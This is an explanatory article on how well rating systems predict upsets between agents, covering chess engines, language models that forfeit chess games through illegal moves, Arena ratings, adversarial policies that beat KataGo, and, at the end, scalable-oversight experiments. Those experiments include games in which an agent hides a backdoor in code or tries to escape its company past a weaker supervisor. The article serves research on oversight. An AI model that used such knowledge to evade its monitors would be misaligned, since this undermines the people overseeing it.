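Chess engines have played a very large number of games against each other, and the favourites score more than the Elo formula predicts, whereas human favourites score less. Language models have played far fewer games, and many of those ended because a model gave an illegal move or failed to answer in the required format. Their upset rates therefore depend on these errors as well as on skill.

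### Favourites among chess engines

Berg fitted the same regression to his human games and to nearly 100,000 engine games from the CCRL site. He standardised White's rating and the rating gap, so each coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. The engine figures below are the midpoints of his 95% intervals.

| Effect on White's score, in percentage points | Human games | Engine games |
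|---|---|---|
| Average excess over the prediction | +4.1 | +5.1 |
| White's rating one standard deviation higher | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| White's rating advantage one standard deviation larger | −1.7 | +2.3 |

The last row changes sign between humans and engines, which means that human favourites score less than predicted while engine favourites score more. The interval for engines runs from 2.1 to 2.5, so chance cannot explain the change.

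Berg gives the example of an engine rated 3,400 playing White against one rated 3,200. He puts its advantage at the equivalent of 119 rating points. These points must be in addition to the 200-point rating gap, because a total advantage of 119 would mean that favourites did worse than predicted. The effective gap is then 319 points, which lowers the underdog's expected score from 24.0% to 13.7%.

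Playing White accounts for about 39 of the 119 points. Averaged over both colours, his model gives the weaker engine roughly 19%, the same as the formula gives for a 250-point gap. Human gaps had to be reduced by about a fifth to match results, whereas this engine gap has to be increased by about a quarter.

The stretch applies only to gaps of about this size. Extending Berg's example in a straight line to a gap of 400 points would subtract more than nine percentage points from the 9.1% that the formula predicts for the underdog. His data include no gaps above 595 points, so they cannot show how often an engine would beat one rated 1,000 points higher.

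### Possible reasons for the reversal

Berg reports the reversal without testing an explanation, so what follows is conjecture.

Steadier play by engines cannot by itself produce the error if the ratings come from the same games. An engine does not get tired or underestimate an opponent, so it should waste fewer winning positions than a person would. But a maximum-likelihood fit would give steadier favourites higher ratings, so the errors across the fitted games could not show an overall trend with the rating gap.

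CCRL's rating method is a better candidate. CCRL (2026) used the rating program Bayeselo for its blitz list, which covers 1.96 million games by 2,782 chess programs, and probably also uses it for the slower games that Berg studied. Bayeselo fits a model with a draw margin, like Milvang's, rather than the plain Elo formula. By default, it then rescales the ratings so that predictions for nearly equal programs agree with Elo's.

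Rescaling near the centre leaves a mismatch further out that grows with the draw rate. If equal engines draw 46% of their games, a model of this kind gives the underdog 23.2% at a gap of 200 points. If they draw 70%, it gives 19.5%, close to the 19% implied by Berg's example. Draw rates among his engines covered this range. This suggests that the draw model may explain Berg's figure, but confirming that would require refitting the CCRL games with a different draw model.

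Two smaller effects could add to the error. Bayeselo also uses a prior, which pulls ratings closer together and makes favourites look weaker than they are, although this matters little for an engine with hundreds of games. Berg kept only games between engines rated above 2,900, while the ratings also depend on games against weaker opponents.

The factor of a quarter may reflect one rating program rather than anything about machines, so an analyst should not apply it to other agents.

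### Ratings from games among relatives

The 88 programs in Berg's data appeared in more than 700 versions. Developers often measure progress by playing a new version against the previous one, which can overstate how much better the new version will do against other opponents.

Suppose a developer releases ten new versions of a program, each of which beats its predecessor in 64% of games. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 100 rating points, so the last version is rated about 1,000 points above the original. But a program trained on games against its predecessor may learn to exploit mistakes that other opponents do not make. If half of each gain comes from this, the last version would be only 500 points stronger against other programs. An outside program as strong as the original would then beat it in 5.3% of games, rather than the predicted 0.3%.

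DeepMind's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) included AlphaGo's matches against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in its rating calculation, because self-play alone would have produced unrealistically high ratings. The paper rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and an earlier version, AlphaGo Master, at 4,858. At that gap, the rating formula predicts that Master would win 13% of games, and it won 11 of the 100 they played.

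The agreement is good, but those two agents are closely related. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, was rated 3,144. The rating gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero implies one upset in about 127,000 games, which nobody has tested.

Including near-identical versions of a program in the pool can also make a rating gap too small. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) constructed an example in which agent A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. When the pool contains ten copies of B, the narrow results against B dominate the fit, and Elo gives A only a 63% chance against C. The predicted upset rate is therefore 37%, while the true rate is 10%. A pool full of near-identical versions can thus give precise ratings that still predict a particular pairing badly. Weighting the games by program instead of by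 version would reduce the effect.

### What an Arena rating predicts

The best-known ratings of language models come from users' votes on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A model rated 400 points below another is expected to get one in eleven of the votes between them, counting a tie as half a vote. This is not an estimate of how often it would beat the other model at chess or in a negotiation.

In an Arena battle, two models answer the same user without acting against each other. The user may choose the weaker model's answer because it is shorter or friendlier.

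Careless votes also limit how large an Arena gap can become. If users cast one vote in ten at random, a model whose answers were always worse would still get 5% of the votes. Its gap in direct battles could then never exceed about 510 points, even though it might never win a contest of skill. An Arena gap can therefore greatly overstate the weaker model's chance in such a contest. It can also understate that chance if the stronger model owes its rating mainly to style.

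Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, criticised how Arena ran its leaderboard. Some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result; Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Companies with proprietary models also received more battles, which gave them more data on what Arena's users like. Arena retired many models, often open ones, which weakened the links between the remaining models.

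Arena's organisers replied that any developer could test models before release. They also rejected the simulation behind the claim about private testing, because it assumed that a company's versions were all equally good. Versions differ in quality, so a company that publishes its best one has not necessarily exaggerated how good that version is.

If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, and each provisional rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high on average. Votes cast after release would then reduce this error. An error of 20 points can change which model ranks first, but at a gap of 400 points it changes the underdog's chance only from 9.1% to 10.1%.

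The other criticisms matter more for estimating upsets. If a company has tuned its model to Arena's users, part of the model's lead will disappear in a different task. Retiring old models also removes direct battles between generations, so a large rating gap between an old model and a new one depends on the results of a chain of intermediate models.

### Language models against a chess engine

Games between language models give more direct evidence. Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site, opened its Game Arena in 2025 with a single-elimination chess tournament. The organisers seeded the models from test matches and promised a continuously updated leaderboard, according to *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* A knockout tournament is a poor source of upset rates because it has few matches and the weakest models play least. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) reported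 that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings, but did not report upset rates or forfeits.

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) includes enough detail for a rough test. Language models played Black against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill. Its lowest level is rated about 250 on the Chess.com scale, and each further level adds 125 points. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, played about 33 games at each of six levels. Its fitted rating was 758, or 723 without the 35 points the researchers added to compensate for always playing Black.

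| Engine's rating | o3's predicted score | o3's actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 94% | 82% |
| 375 | 88% | 73% |
| 500 | 78% | 76% |
| 625 | 64% | 68% |
| 750 | 46% | 72% |
| 1,375 | 2% | 3% |

The agreement in the last row means little, because 3% of 33 games is a single point. In the first row, the weakest engine took 18% of the points when the formula predicted 6%, which looks like a much fatter tail than the logistic one.

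A faulty rating scale is a more likely explanation. The engine's rating rises by 500 points between its lowest and fifth levels, but o3's score against it falls only from 82% to 72%, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 100 points. The score of xAI's Grok 3 Mini falls from 51.5% to 25% over the same levels, which corresponds to about 200 points. Both estimated differences have standard errors of around 100 points, so a true difference of 500 is very unlikely. At least against language models, the engine's weakest levels seem to be much closer in strength than their Chess.com ratings suggest.

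A rating anchored to an engine inherits errors of this kind. The confidence interval around o3's rating of 758 covers luck in the games but not errors in the engine's ratings. The analyst can check those ratings by having the engine's levels play each other.

### Losing to an opponent that moves at random

Games against a program that picks legal moves at random measure the floor directly. Kolasani and colleagues ran such games for more than 50 models. A model could ask to see the board or the list of legal moves, and it lost if it repeatedly gave an invalid response or took too many turns to choose a move.

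| Model | Games | Lost to the random player |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 33 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 30 | 10% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 44 | 2% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 159 | 0% |
| o3 (medium) | 48 | 0% |

All of these losses came from failures to follow the instructions for making a move, not from checkmate. Another 35 models lost all 30 of their games the same way.

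Neither standard curve would predict these upsets from chess skill. The upsets also limit the rating gaps that such games can produce. A model that loses 30% of its games to a helpless opponent, and wins the rest, looks only 147 points stronger than that opponent.

A model with no recorded losses could still have a floor on its loss rate. The 95% upper limit on that rate is 1.9% for o4-mini, which played 159 games, and 6% for o3, which played 48. Draws were common even for models that rarely lapsed. For example, o4-mini drew 31% of its games, often because it stalemated the random player or had too few pieces left to force checkmate.

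The results against the random player also exclude timeouts. Against the engine's second level, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting failed to answer within ten minutes in 8 of 30 games. Raising the limit to 20 minutes barely helped, as it still timed out in 7 of 29 games.

The way timeouts are counted changes the rating considerably. Kolasani and colleagues write that they scored timeouts in games against the engine as losses, but the game totals in their results match the number of completed games. At the engine's lowest level, o4-mini scored 61% in the 27 games it completed. Adding its six timeouts as losses lowers the score to 50%, a difference of nearly 80 rating points.

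### Forfeits between models

Lapses also decide many games between language models. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, ran a league of such models and rated them with Glicko. They also included a player that moved at random and Maia-1100, a chess program trained to play like a human amateur.

The random player won 91 of its 284 games (32%), and 87 of those wins were forfeits. Its rating of 1524 put it above Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, at 1483. Excluding those forfeits, it won 4 of 197 games, or 2%. Both upset rates are correct, but the first measures how often a language model loses to random play for any reason, while the second measures how often it loses when it completes the game.

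Forfeits were most common when the models did not receive a list of legal moves. DeepSeek-V3 played 48 games under that condition at its normal setting, and every one ended in a forfeit, 34 by its opponents and 14 by DeepSeek-V3. Its rating is therefore almost useless for predicting which side would win if both kept to the rules.

Liu and colleagues list 600 wins across the league, 353 of them by forfeit. They list only 523 losses, 184 of them by forfeit, presumably because the list of losses leaves out some players. Forfeits therefore decided about 59% of the games that had a winner according to the list of wins, but about 35% according to the list of losses.

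Maia-1100 won all 44 of its games against language models. Its rating of 2220 was 272 points above that of o3, the best language model, and the formula predicts that o3 would score about 17% against it. Because Maia had a perfect record, the size of this gap depends on the rating system's starting assumptions and is probably too small. The 44 wins alone show only that language models like these beat Maia in less than about 7% of games.

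### The rules set the height of the floor

A small error rate per move can become a large one per game. Suppose a model tries an illegal move 2% of the time and makes 40 moves per game. If the first illegal move loses, the model forfeits 55% of its games. If it gets a second attempt after an illegal move and its errors are independent, it forfeits 1.6%. But if half of its second attempts are also illegal, it forfeits 33%.

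The chess benchmarks differ widely in how many illegal moves they allow. ChessBenchLLM, an online ladder for language models, allows one retry after an illegal move, and the model loses the game if the retry is also illegal. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) ends a game only after ten illegal attempts in a row on the same turn. If errors were independent, this would almost never happen, yet more models lost this way in chess than in the simpler games of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. The models must have been repeating their mistakes, so extra attempts lower the floor less than independence would imply.

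The floor may also differ between opponents. Liu and colleagues found that about 13% of responses were invalid early in the game but less than 6% late in long games, when fewer pieces remained. An opponent that keeps the position complicated could therefore provoke more lapses than one that exchanges pieces. A stronger favourite also wins sooner, so it has fewer moves in which to lapse. An analyst who uses the constant floor f from earlier has to estimate it from games similar in length and difficulty to the ones in question.

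Software around a model can remove much of the floor without improving the model's chess. Kolasani and colleagues had GPT-4.1 combine suggestions from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller model into a final answer. Against the random player, the score rose from 42% for Gemini alone to 79%, and every game ended normally. The same arrangement raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 32% to 63%. GPT-4.1 is a weak chess player, so most of the gain probably came from following the format more reliably. The rating therefore describes the whole system, including its prompts and retries, and an analyst should measure the lapse rate with the software the agent will actually use.

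The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so their lapse rates should not be used as estimates for later models. The results show that language models can have a substantial floor, but not how high that floor is for a current model.

### The missing test at large gaps

Nobody appears to have published a calibration test for AI agents at rating gaps above about 600 points. The largest gaps between Berg's engines are just below that, and the chess studies of language models have too few games at each gap for such a test.

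ChessBenchLLM already publishes some of the necessary records, in a log of 5,573 games that gives the reason each one ended. An analyst could fit ratings to half of the games, group the other half into bands by rating gap, and calculate the upset rate in each band with and without forfeits. If forfeits cause the floor, the rate with forfeits should level off at large gaps while the rate without them keeps falling.

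## When one rating per agent is not enough

Every estimate so far depends only on the difference between two agents' ratings. Even with unlimited data, such an estimate can be badly wrong if one rating per agent cannot fit the results of all pairings.

The results must be *additive*, meaning that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. On the rating scale, the gap between A and C must be the sum of the other two gaps. *Transitivity* is a weaker condition, which requires only that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Results can therefore be transitive without being additive.

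Rock, paper, scissors breaks both conditions. Elo gives the three moves equal ratings and predicts 50% for every pairing, although one move always beats the other. Cycles also occur in games of skill. Lanctot and colleagues cite studies that found them among Go programs and in the records of human chess players.

### Close pairings that do not add up

Additivity can fail badly even without a cycle. In an example Lanctot and colleagues used to study copied agents, A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. An analyst who had seen only the two close pairings would use Elo to estimate C's chance against A at about 43%, when it is actually 10%.

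1. A's 55% against B means odds of 1.22 to 1, or a gap of 35 points.
2. B's 52% against C means odds of 1.08 to 1, or a gap of 14 points.
3. The gap between A and C should therefore be 49 points, which gives C a 43% chance.

C actually wins 10% of these games, which corresponds to a gap of 382 points. The normal curve also predicts 43%, so changing the curve would not help. Playing more games in the two close pairings would not help either. Results like these could arise if C has a weakness that A can exploit but B cannot.

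Adding games between A and C improves the estimate but does not correct it. If all three pairings play equally often, the best-fitting ratings give these predictions:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 67% |
| B against C | 52% | 64% |
| A against C | 90% | 78% |

The fit spreads the conflict evenly across the three pairings, so each prediction is wrong by 12 percentage points. It predicts that C beats A 22% of the time, more than twice the true rate, even though the data include direct results for that pairing.

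### Ratings in the wrong order

A single rating per agent can even predict the wrong favourite. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of three-player games where this happens because player 1 has a small advantage over both of the others, while player 2 has a large advantage over player 3. For example, player 1 might win 60% of games against each opponent, and player 2 might win 95% against player 3.

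There is no cycle, and player 1 is the best player in the sense that no opponent beats them more than half the time. But if every pairing plays equally often, player 2 has the higher average score, 67.5% against 60%. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) proved in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that the best-fitting Elo ratings then rank players by average score. Player 2's rating is therefore 39 points higher than player 1's. The formula gives player 2 a 56% chance of beating player 1, when the true chance is 40%, and gives player 3 a 21% chance of beating player 2, when the true chance is 5%.

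An uneven schedule can produce much larger errors. Tang and colleagues constructed a five-player example in which player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games, but the two never meet. The only results connecting them are these:

- Player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of games.
- Player 4 beats player 5 in 51%.
- Player 3 beats player 5 in 99%.

Adding these gaps puts player 3 about 644 points above player 2, so the formula gives player 2 a 2.4% chance of beating player 3 instead of 60%. The calculation leaves out that player 2 also beats player 5 in 99% of games.

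Bootstrapping does not reveal the error. From 10,000 simulated games, the 90% intervals were about 125 to 203 points for player 2 and 726 to 813 for player 3. They measure chance variation in the games played and contain no information about the pairing that never occurred. Rating gaps between old and new models on Arena can have the same problem.

### Giving each player a second number

Bertrand and colleagues proposed rating each player on both *strength* and *consistency*. A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. On the Elo scale, their formula becomes

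underdog's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(v₁v₂D/400))

where D is the gap in strength and v₁ and v₂ are the two players' consistencies. If every player has a consistency of 1, this is the ordinary Elo formula.

The second number resolves the three-player example. One solution is:

| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 352 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 209 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 |

Player 1 is 352 points stronger than player 3, but multiplying that gap by their consistencies of 0.20 and 1.00 reduces it to an effective 70 points, which gives player 1 the correct 60% chance of winning. Player 2 is only 209 points stronger than player 3, but their effective gap is 511 points, which gives player 2 a 95% chance. Players 1 and 2 also have an effective gap of 70 points, which gives player 1 the correct 60% chance.

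Six numbers can always reproduce the results of three pairings, so this perfect fit is not evidence for the method. Larger pools can test it. Bertrand and colleagues took a collection of games played by computer programs, hid a fifth of the pairings, and predicted the missing win rates from the rest. Their rating was more accurate than Elo on average, especially in games known for cycles, such as Blotto, in which players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields.

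Consistency matters most for upsets when the gap in strength is large. If two agents differ by 800 points and the product of their consistencies is 0.5, the effective gap is 400 points and the weaker agent's chance of winning is 9.1% instead of 1.0%. If the product is 1.5, the chance falls to 0.1%.

Vadori and Savani (2023) showed in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* that a rating with two numbers per player can also misorder players in a transitive game. They restored the correct order with one number per player by compressing the win rates before fitting, so that a 60% record and a 95% record count almost equally. The ranking then depends mainly on which opponents each player usually beats. The method suits ranking better than estimating upsets, because the compression removes most of the difference between 60% and 95%, which an upset estimate needs.

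### A doubtful model that predicts well

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model, which underlies the Elo formula, on eight sets of real results. Seven came from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone and the board game renju, and the eighth from users' votes between language models on Arena. Their main test works like this:

1. Split the games at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to calculate two extra numbers for each game in the second half.
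3. Fit the second half with and without the extra numbers.
4. Compare the improvement in fit with what luck would produce if the Bradley-Terry model were true.

The improvement was too large to attribute to chance in all eight cases. The evidence was weakest for Arena, where chance alone would produce an improvement that large in about 1 in 1,000 tests.

The rejections for Arena and Hearthstone are among the more informative ones because they are direct evidence against additivity. The researchers first used the players' ratings from the first half as the extra numbers and found no significant improvement. They then tried numbers designed to capture non-additive patterns, similar to those in the two-number rating, and these improved the fit. Needing a second attempt slightly weakens the Arena result.

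For the other six datasets, the extra numbers were the players' ordinary ratings, and it is unclear why they would help. The plain model can absorb the difference between two players' ordinary ratings by adjusting its own ratings. The sum carries no information about the winner, because the researchers listed the players in random order. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fits that stopped before reaching the optimum.

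Another test used ratings recalculated after each game, which avoids most of this difficulty. It rejected the model for all eight datasets when K was about 14, but for only six when K was about 2. Changes in the players' strength could explain those rejections just as well as a failure of additivity could.

Chess programs are a cleaner case because each version's strength stays fixed. Tang and colleagues report that a 2018 study by Oliveira, Ailon and Davidov found the Bradley-Terry model a poor fit for matches among about 200 chess programs. The poor fit could still come from the shape of the model's curve or the handling of draws, rather than from giving each program a single rating.

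Despite these failures, simple ratings often predicted the next game better than more complex ones. Tang and colleagues measured this with *log-loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual result, averaged over all games. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693. They compared Elo2k, which gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles, with three systems that predict from a single strength per player.

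| Dataset | Average games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Elo2k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 |
| Language models on Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 |

Plain Elo beat Elo2k on five of the eight datasets. On chess and Go it was slightly behind, but TrueSkill beat both.

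The main reason is sparse data. Elo2k can represent patterns that Elo cannot, but it needs more games to learn them because it has more numbers to estimate for each player. In the researchers' experiments, it generally needed about 1,000 games per player before its flexibility improved its forecasts. When they kept only Go players with thousands of games each, Elo2k overtook Elo.

Arena is an exception. Although each model had over 23,000 battles, Elo2k gained nothing over Elo, because even its best possible fit was hardly better. Departures from additivity in Arena votes therefore seem to be small, even if they are statistically significant.

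A typical test of AI agents has few agents and can have many games, so it is more like the Hearthstone dataset, which covered 27 types of deck, than like online chess. The success of simple ratings among thousands of occasional players is therefore a poor reason to rely on them for ten agents that can each play 5,000 games.

Log-loss is also a weak test of upset rates, because games between near equals account for most of the average. Suppose one game in 100 has a rating gap of 1,200 points, and the underdog's true chance of winning those games is 1% instead of the 0.1% the formula predicts. This tenfold error adds only about 0.00014 to the average log-loss, less than a third of the difference between Elo and Glicko on Arena.

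### Programs trained to beat one opponent

A clear failure of a single rating comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs called *adversaries* solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Each adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position to get the network's response, but could not see inside it.

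The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A rule against early passing stopped this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. The researchers then repeated the training against the protected version and found a second, more serious weakness.

The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, many more than it needs to beat the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

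Yet amateur players beat the adversary. Suppose, for illustration, that KataGo is 2,000 points stronger than an amateur who beats the adversary in three games out of four. Adding the two rating gaps would put the adversary 2,191 points below KataGo, so it would be expected to beat KataGo about once in 300,000 games.

Rating KataGo, the adversary and the amateur in one pool would not produce sensible results. If they played equally often and the amateur never beat KataGo, the best-fitting ratings would put the adversary first and give the amateur a 41% chance against KataGo.

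This cycle was unexpected at such a high level of play. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, and Wang and colleagues point out that their own result conflicts with this. The two findings may be compatible, since adversaries trained against one opponent do not normally appear in a pool of strong players.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server. An exploit that takes extensive training to discover can therefore be easy for later opponents to use.

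### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developers began adding examples of the ring strategy to its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced the usual type of neural network with a *vision transformer*, in case the network's design had caused the weakness. Each adversary in the table was trained to beat either the program in its row or an earlier version with the same defence.

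| Program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none prevented them. Most of the successful adversaries still used some version of the ring strategy, but one used a different strategy and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo searching 512 positions per move. More searching also helped, but the 2022 version still lost most of its games at 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

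A defended program can look safe because the attack used to test it is weak. After nine rounds of defence, one program lost 81% of games to a separately trained adversary when it searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. A tester with only that adversary might have concluded that a little more search solved the problem. But the adversary from the final round still won 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move.

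The newest KataGo version in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates should not be applied to later versions. So far, training against a known attack has stopped that attack but not a newly trained variant. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually work.

### Estimating one particular pairing

An analyst who needs the upset rate for one pairing should have the two agents play each other if possible. In the example where C beats A in 10% of games, 100 direct games would measure the rate with a standard error of three percentage points. The estimate through B would stay at 43% no matter how many games B played. Direct play takes many games to measure the rate well when upsets are very rare, but a few hundred can reveal an error of this size.

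The next step is to look for pairings that the ratings predict badly. For each pairing, the *residual* is the actual win rate minus the predicted one. Dividing the residual by √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the predicted win rate and n is the number of games, shows roughly how surprising it is.

Residuals can understate the model's error on a pairing, because the ratings were fitted to that pairing's results. It is better to leave out one pairing, refit the ratings and predict the missing results. For A and C, the ordinary residual is 12 percentage points, but the error is 33 points when their pairing is left out.

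Some large residuals will occur by chance. Twenty agents form 190 pairings, and even if the model were perfect, about nine or ten would differ from the prediction by more than 1.96 standard errors. Patterns in the residuals help to identify other causes. If favourites do worse than predicted whenever the rating gap is large, the curve or its scale is probably wrong. If one agent does unusually well against a particular opponent or type of opponent, additivity has failed, and the analyst should use a richer rating or the direct record.

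When direct games are impossible, the well-measured pairings can show how much error to expect in a fitted rating gap. Suppose their actual gaps differ from the fitted gaps by a standard deviation of 200 points, after allowing for luck. Averaging the logistic curve over the same uncertainty for an unplayed pairing with a fitted gap of 800 points raises the underdog's chance from 1.0% to about 1.8%. This correction covers ordinary differences in style between agents like those in the pool, but not an opponent trained to exploit the favourite.

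That opponent needs a separate term:

underdog's chance = (1 − a) × (chance from ratings) + a × w

Here a is the share of contests in which the underdog has been optimised against the favourite, and w is how often such an underdog wins. If a is 1% and w is 90%, the overall chance of an upset at a gap of 800 points rises from 1.0% to 1.9%. At 1,200 points it rises from 0.1% to 1.0%, because optimised underdogs win 0.9% of all contests whatever the rating gap.

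An analyst cannot estimate *a* from past games if opponents have a reason to search for weaknesses, because *a* could rise quickly once someone publishes an exploit. The analyst should therefore calculate the result for several values of *a*, including 100% if every opponent will have the chance to prepare.

Estimating w requires a serious attempt to train an adversary against the exact system in use, with its normal search and software. The estimate should come with a description of the attack, including the computing power it used and its access to the favourite. If the adversary wins none of 300 games, the upper limit of about 1% on its win rate applies only to that adversary, and a better-trained one might win most of its games.

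## Estimating how often a weaker supervisor succeeds against a stronger agent

Some AI developers hope to use weaker models they trust to check the conduct of stronger models they do not yet trust. The general problem of supervising systems more capable than the supervisor is called *scalable oversight*. If each check is a contest that either the *supervisor* or the *supervised agent* wins, a rating model can estimate how often each wins.

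If we put the two models' ratings for general ability into the Elo formula, a supervisor would have a 9.1% chance of beating an agent rated 400 points higher. But this treats supervising and being supervised as the same skill. A model might be good at finding flaws in other models' work and poor at hiding flaws in its own.

### Two ratings for each model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gave every model two *task ratings* for each game they studied, one for playing the supervisor and one for playing the supervised agent. They call the two roles Guard and Houdini. The Elo formula then compares ratings across the roles:

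supervisor's chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((agent's task rating − supervisor's task rating)/400))

Every game has a winner, so the result is a chance of winning and needs no correction for draws.

Each model supervised each of the others, and the researchers fitted the ratings to the table of win rates by maximum likelihood. With 14 models, the table has up to 196 entries, which the fit reduces to 28 ratings, one per model in each role. The researchers bootstrapped the games 200 times to get intervals. Separate ratings for the two roles allow for a game that favours one of them, but the fit still relies on additivity within the game.

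### From general ability to task rating

Task ratings describe only the models that played. To say anything about other models, Engels and colleagues linked each task rating to a *general rating*, for which they used the model's score on Chatbot Arena, an imperfect measure of ability because it comes from users' votes. They expected the link to have three parts:

- Below some general rating g₁, a model cannot play the game properly, and its task rating stays at a low constant level.
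- Between g₁ and a higher rating g₂, each extra general point adds a fixed number of task points. This number is the slope.
- Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, and its task rating stays at a high constant level.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model with a general rating of 1200 has a task rating of 1100 as a supervisor and 900 as an agent, and that an agent's task rating rises one point for each point of general rating. An agent with a general rating of 1500 then has a task rating of 900 + 300 = 1200. The supervisor is 300 points weaker overall but only 100 points weaker at the task, so it succeeds 36% of the time instead of the 15% that the general gap implies. If agents' task ratings stopped rising at a general rating of 1400, this agent's task rating would be 1100 and the supervisor would succeed half the time.

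Few games show all three parts over the range of models tested, so for each role the researchers compared a straight line, a line with a plateau at one end, and a line with plateaus at both ends. They chose among these fits using the Akaike information criterion, under which an extra parameter is justified only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.

They first tried the idea on a counting game, in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose through the middle and levelled off at the top. A ceiling makes sense here. A player who moves first and brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose, so extra ability can't improve the result.

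### Four supervision games

Engels and colleagues then ran four games meant to resemble supervision.

- In Mafia, five villagers act as supervisors and win if they vote out the one hidden mafia player, who wins by lasting until the two sides are equal in number.
- In Debate, the supervisor is a judge who wins by choosing the correct side after two models have argued opposite answers to a question.
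- In Backdoor Code, the agent wins if it adds a working hidden flaw to a program and the supervisor does not flag the program, and otherwise the supervisor wins.
- In Wargames, the supervisor wins if a third model, acting as narrator, rules after five rounds of a simulated crisis that the AI has not escaped from its company.

The fitted lines differ from game to game. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that supervision succeeds when the agent's general rating is 400 points above the supervisor's.

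| Game | Supervisors' rating as general ability rises | Agents' rating as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster than the agents' | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | stays about level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | rises slowly from a higher start | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | stays about level | 9.4% |

These figures assume that the supervisor can work through intermediate models in several steps, rather than in a single contest, and that it uses the number of steps with the best chance of success. An attempt counts as a success only if every step succeeds. The figures for Backdoor Code and Wargames are close to the plain formula's 9.1% only by coincidence, because that formula doesn't account for roles, slopes or steps.

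### Weak points in the estimates

The models' Arena ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a span of 274 points, so at least 126 points of any 400-point gap lie outside the data. Small errors in slope then become large errors in the estimated success rate. If the true slope for agents is 0.25 steeper than the fitted one, the agent's task rating rises by an extra 100 points over 400 general points, and a one-step success rate of 10% falls to 5.9%. If the slope is 0.25 flatter, the rate rises to 16.5%.

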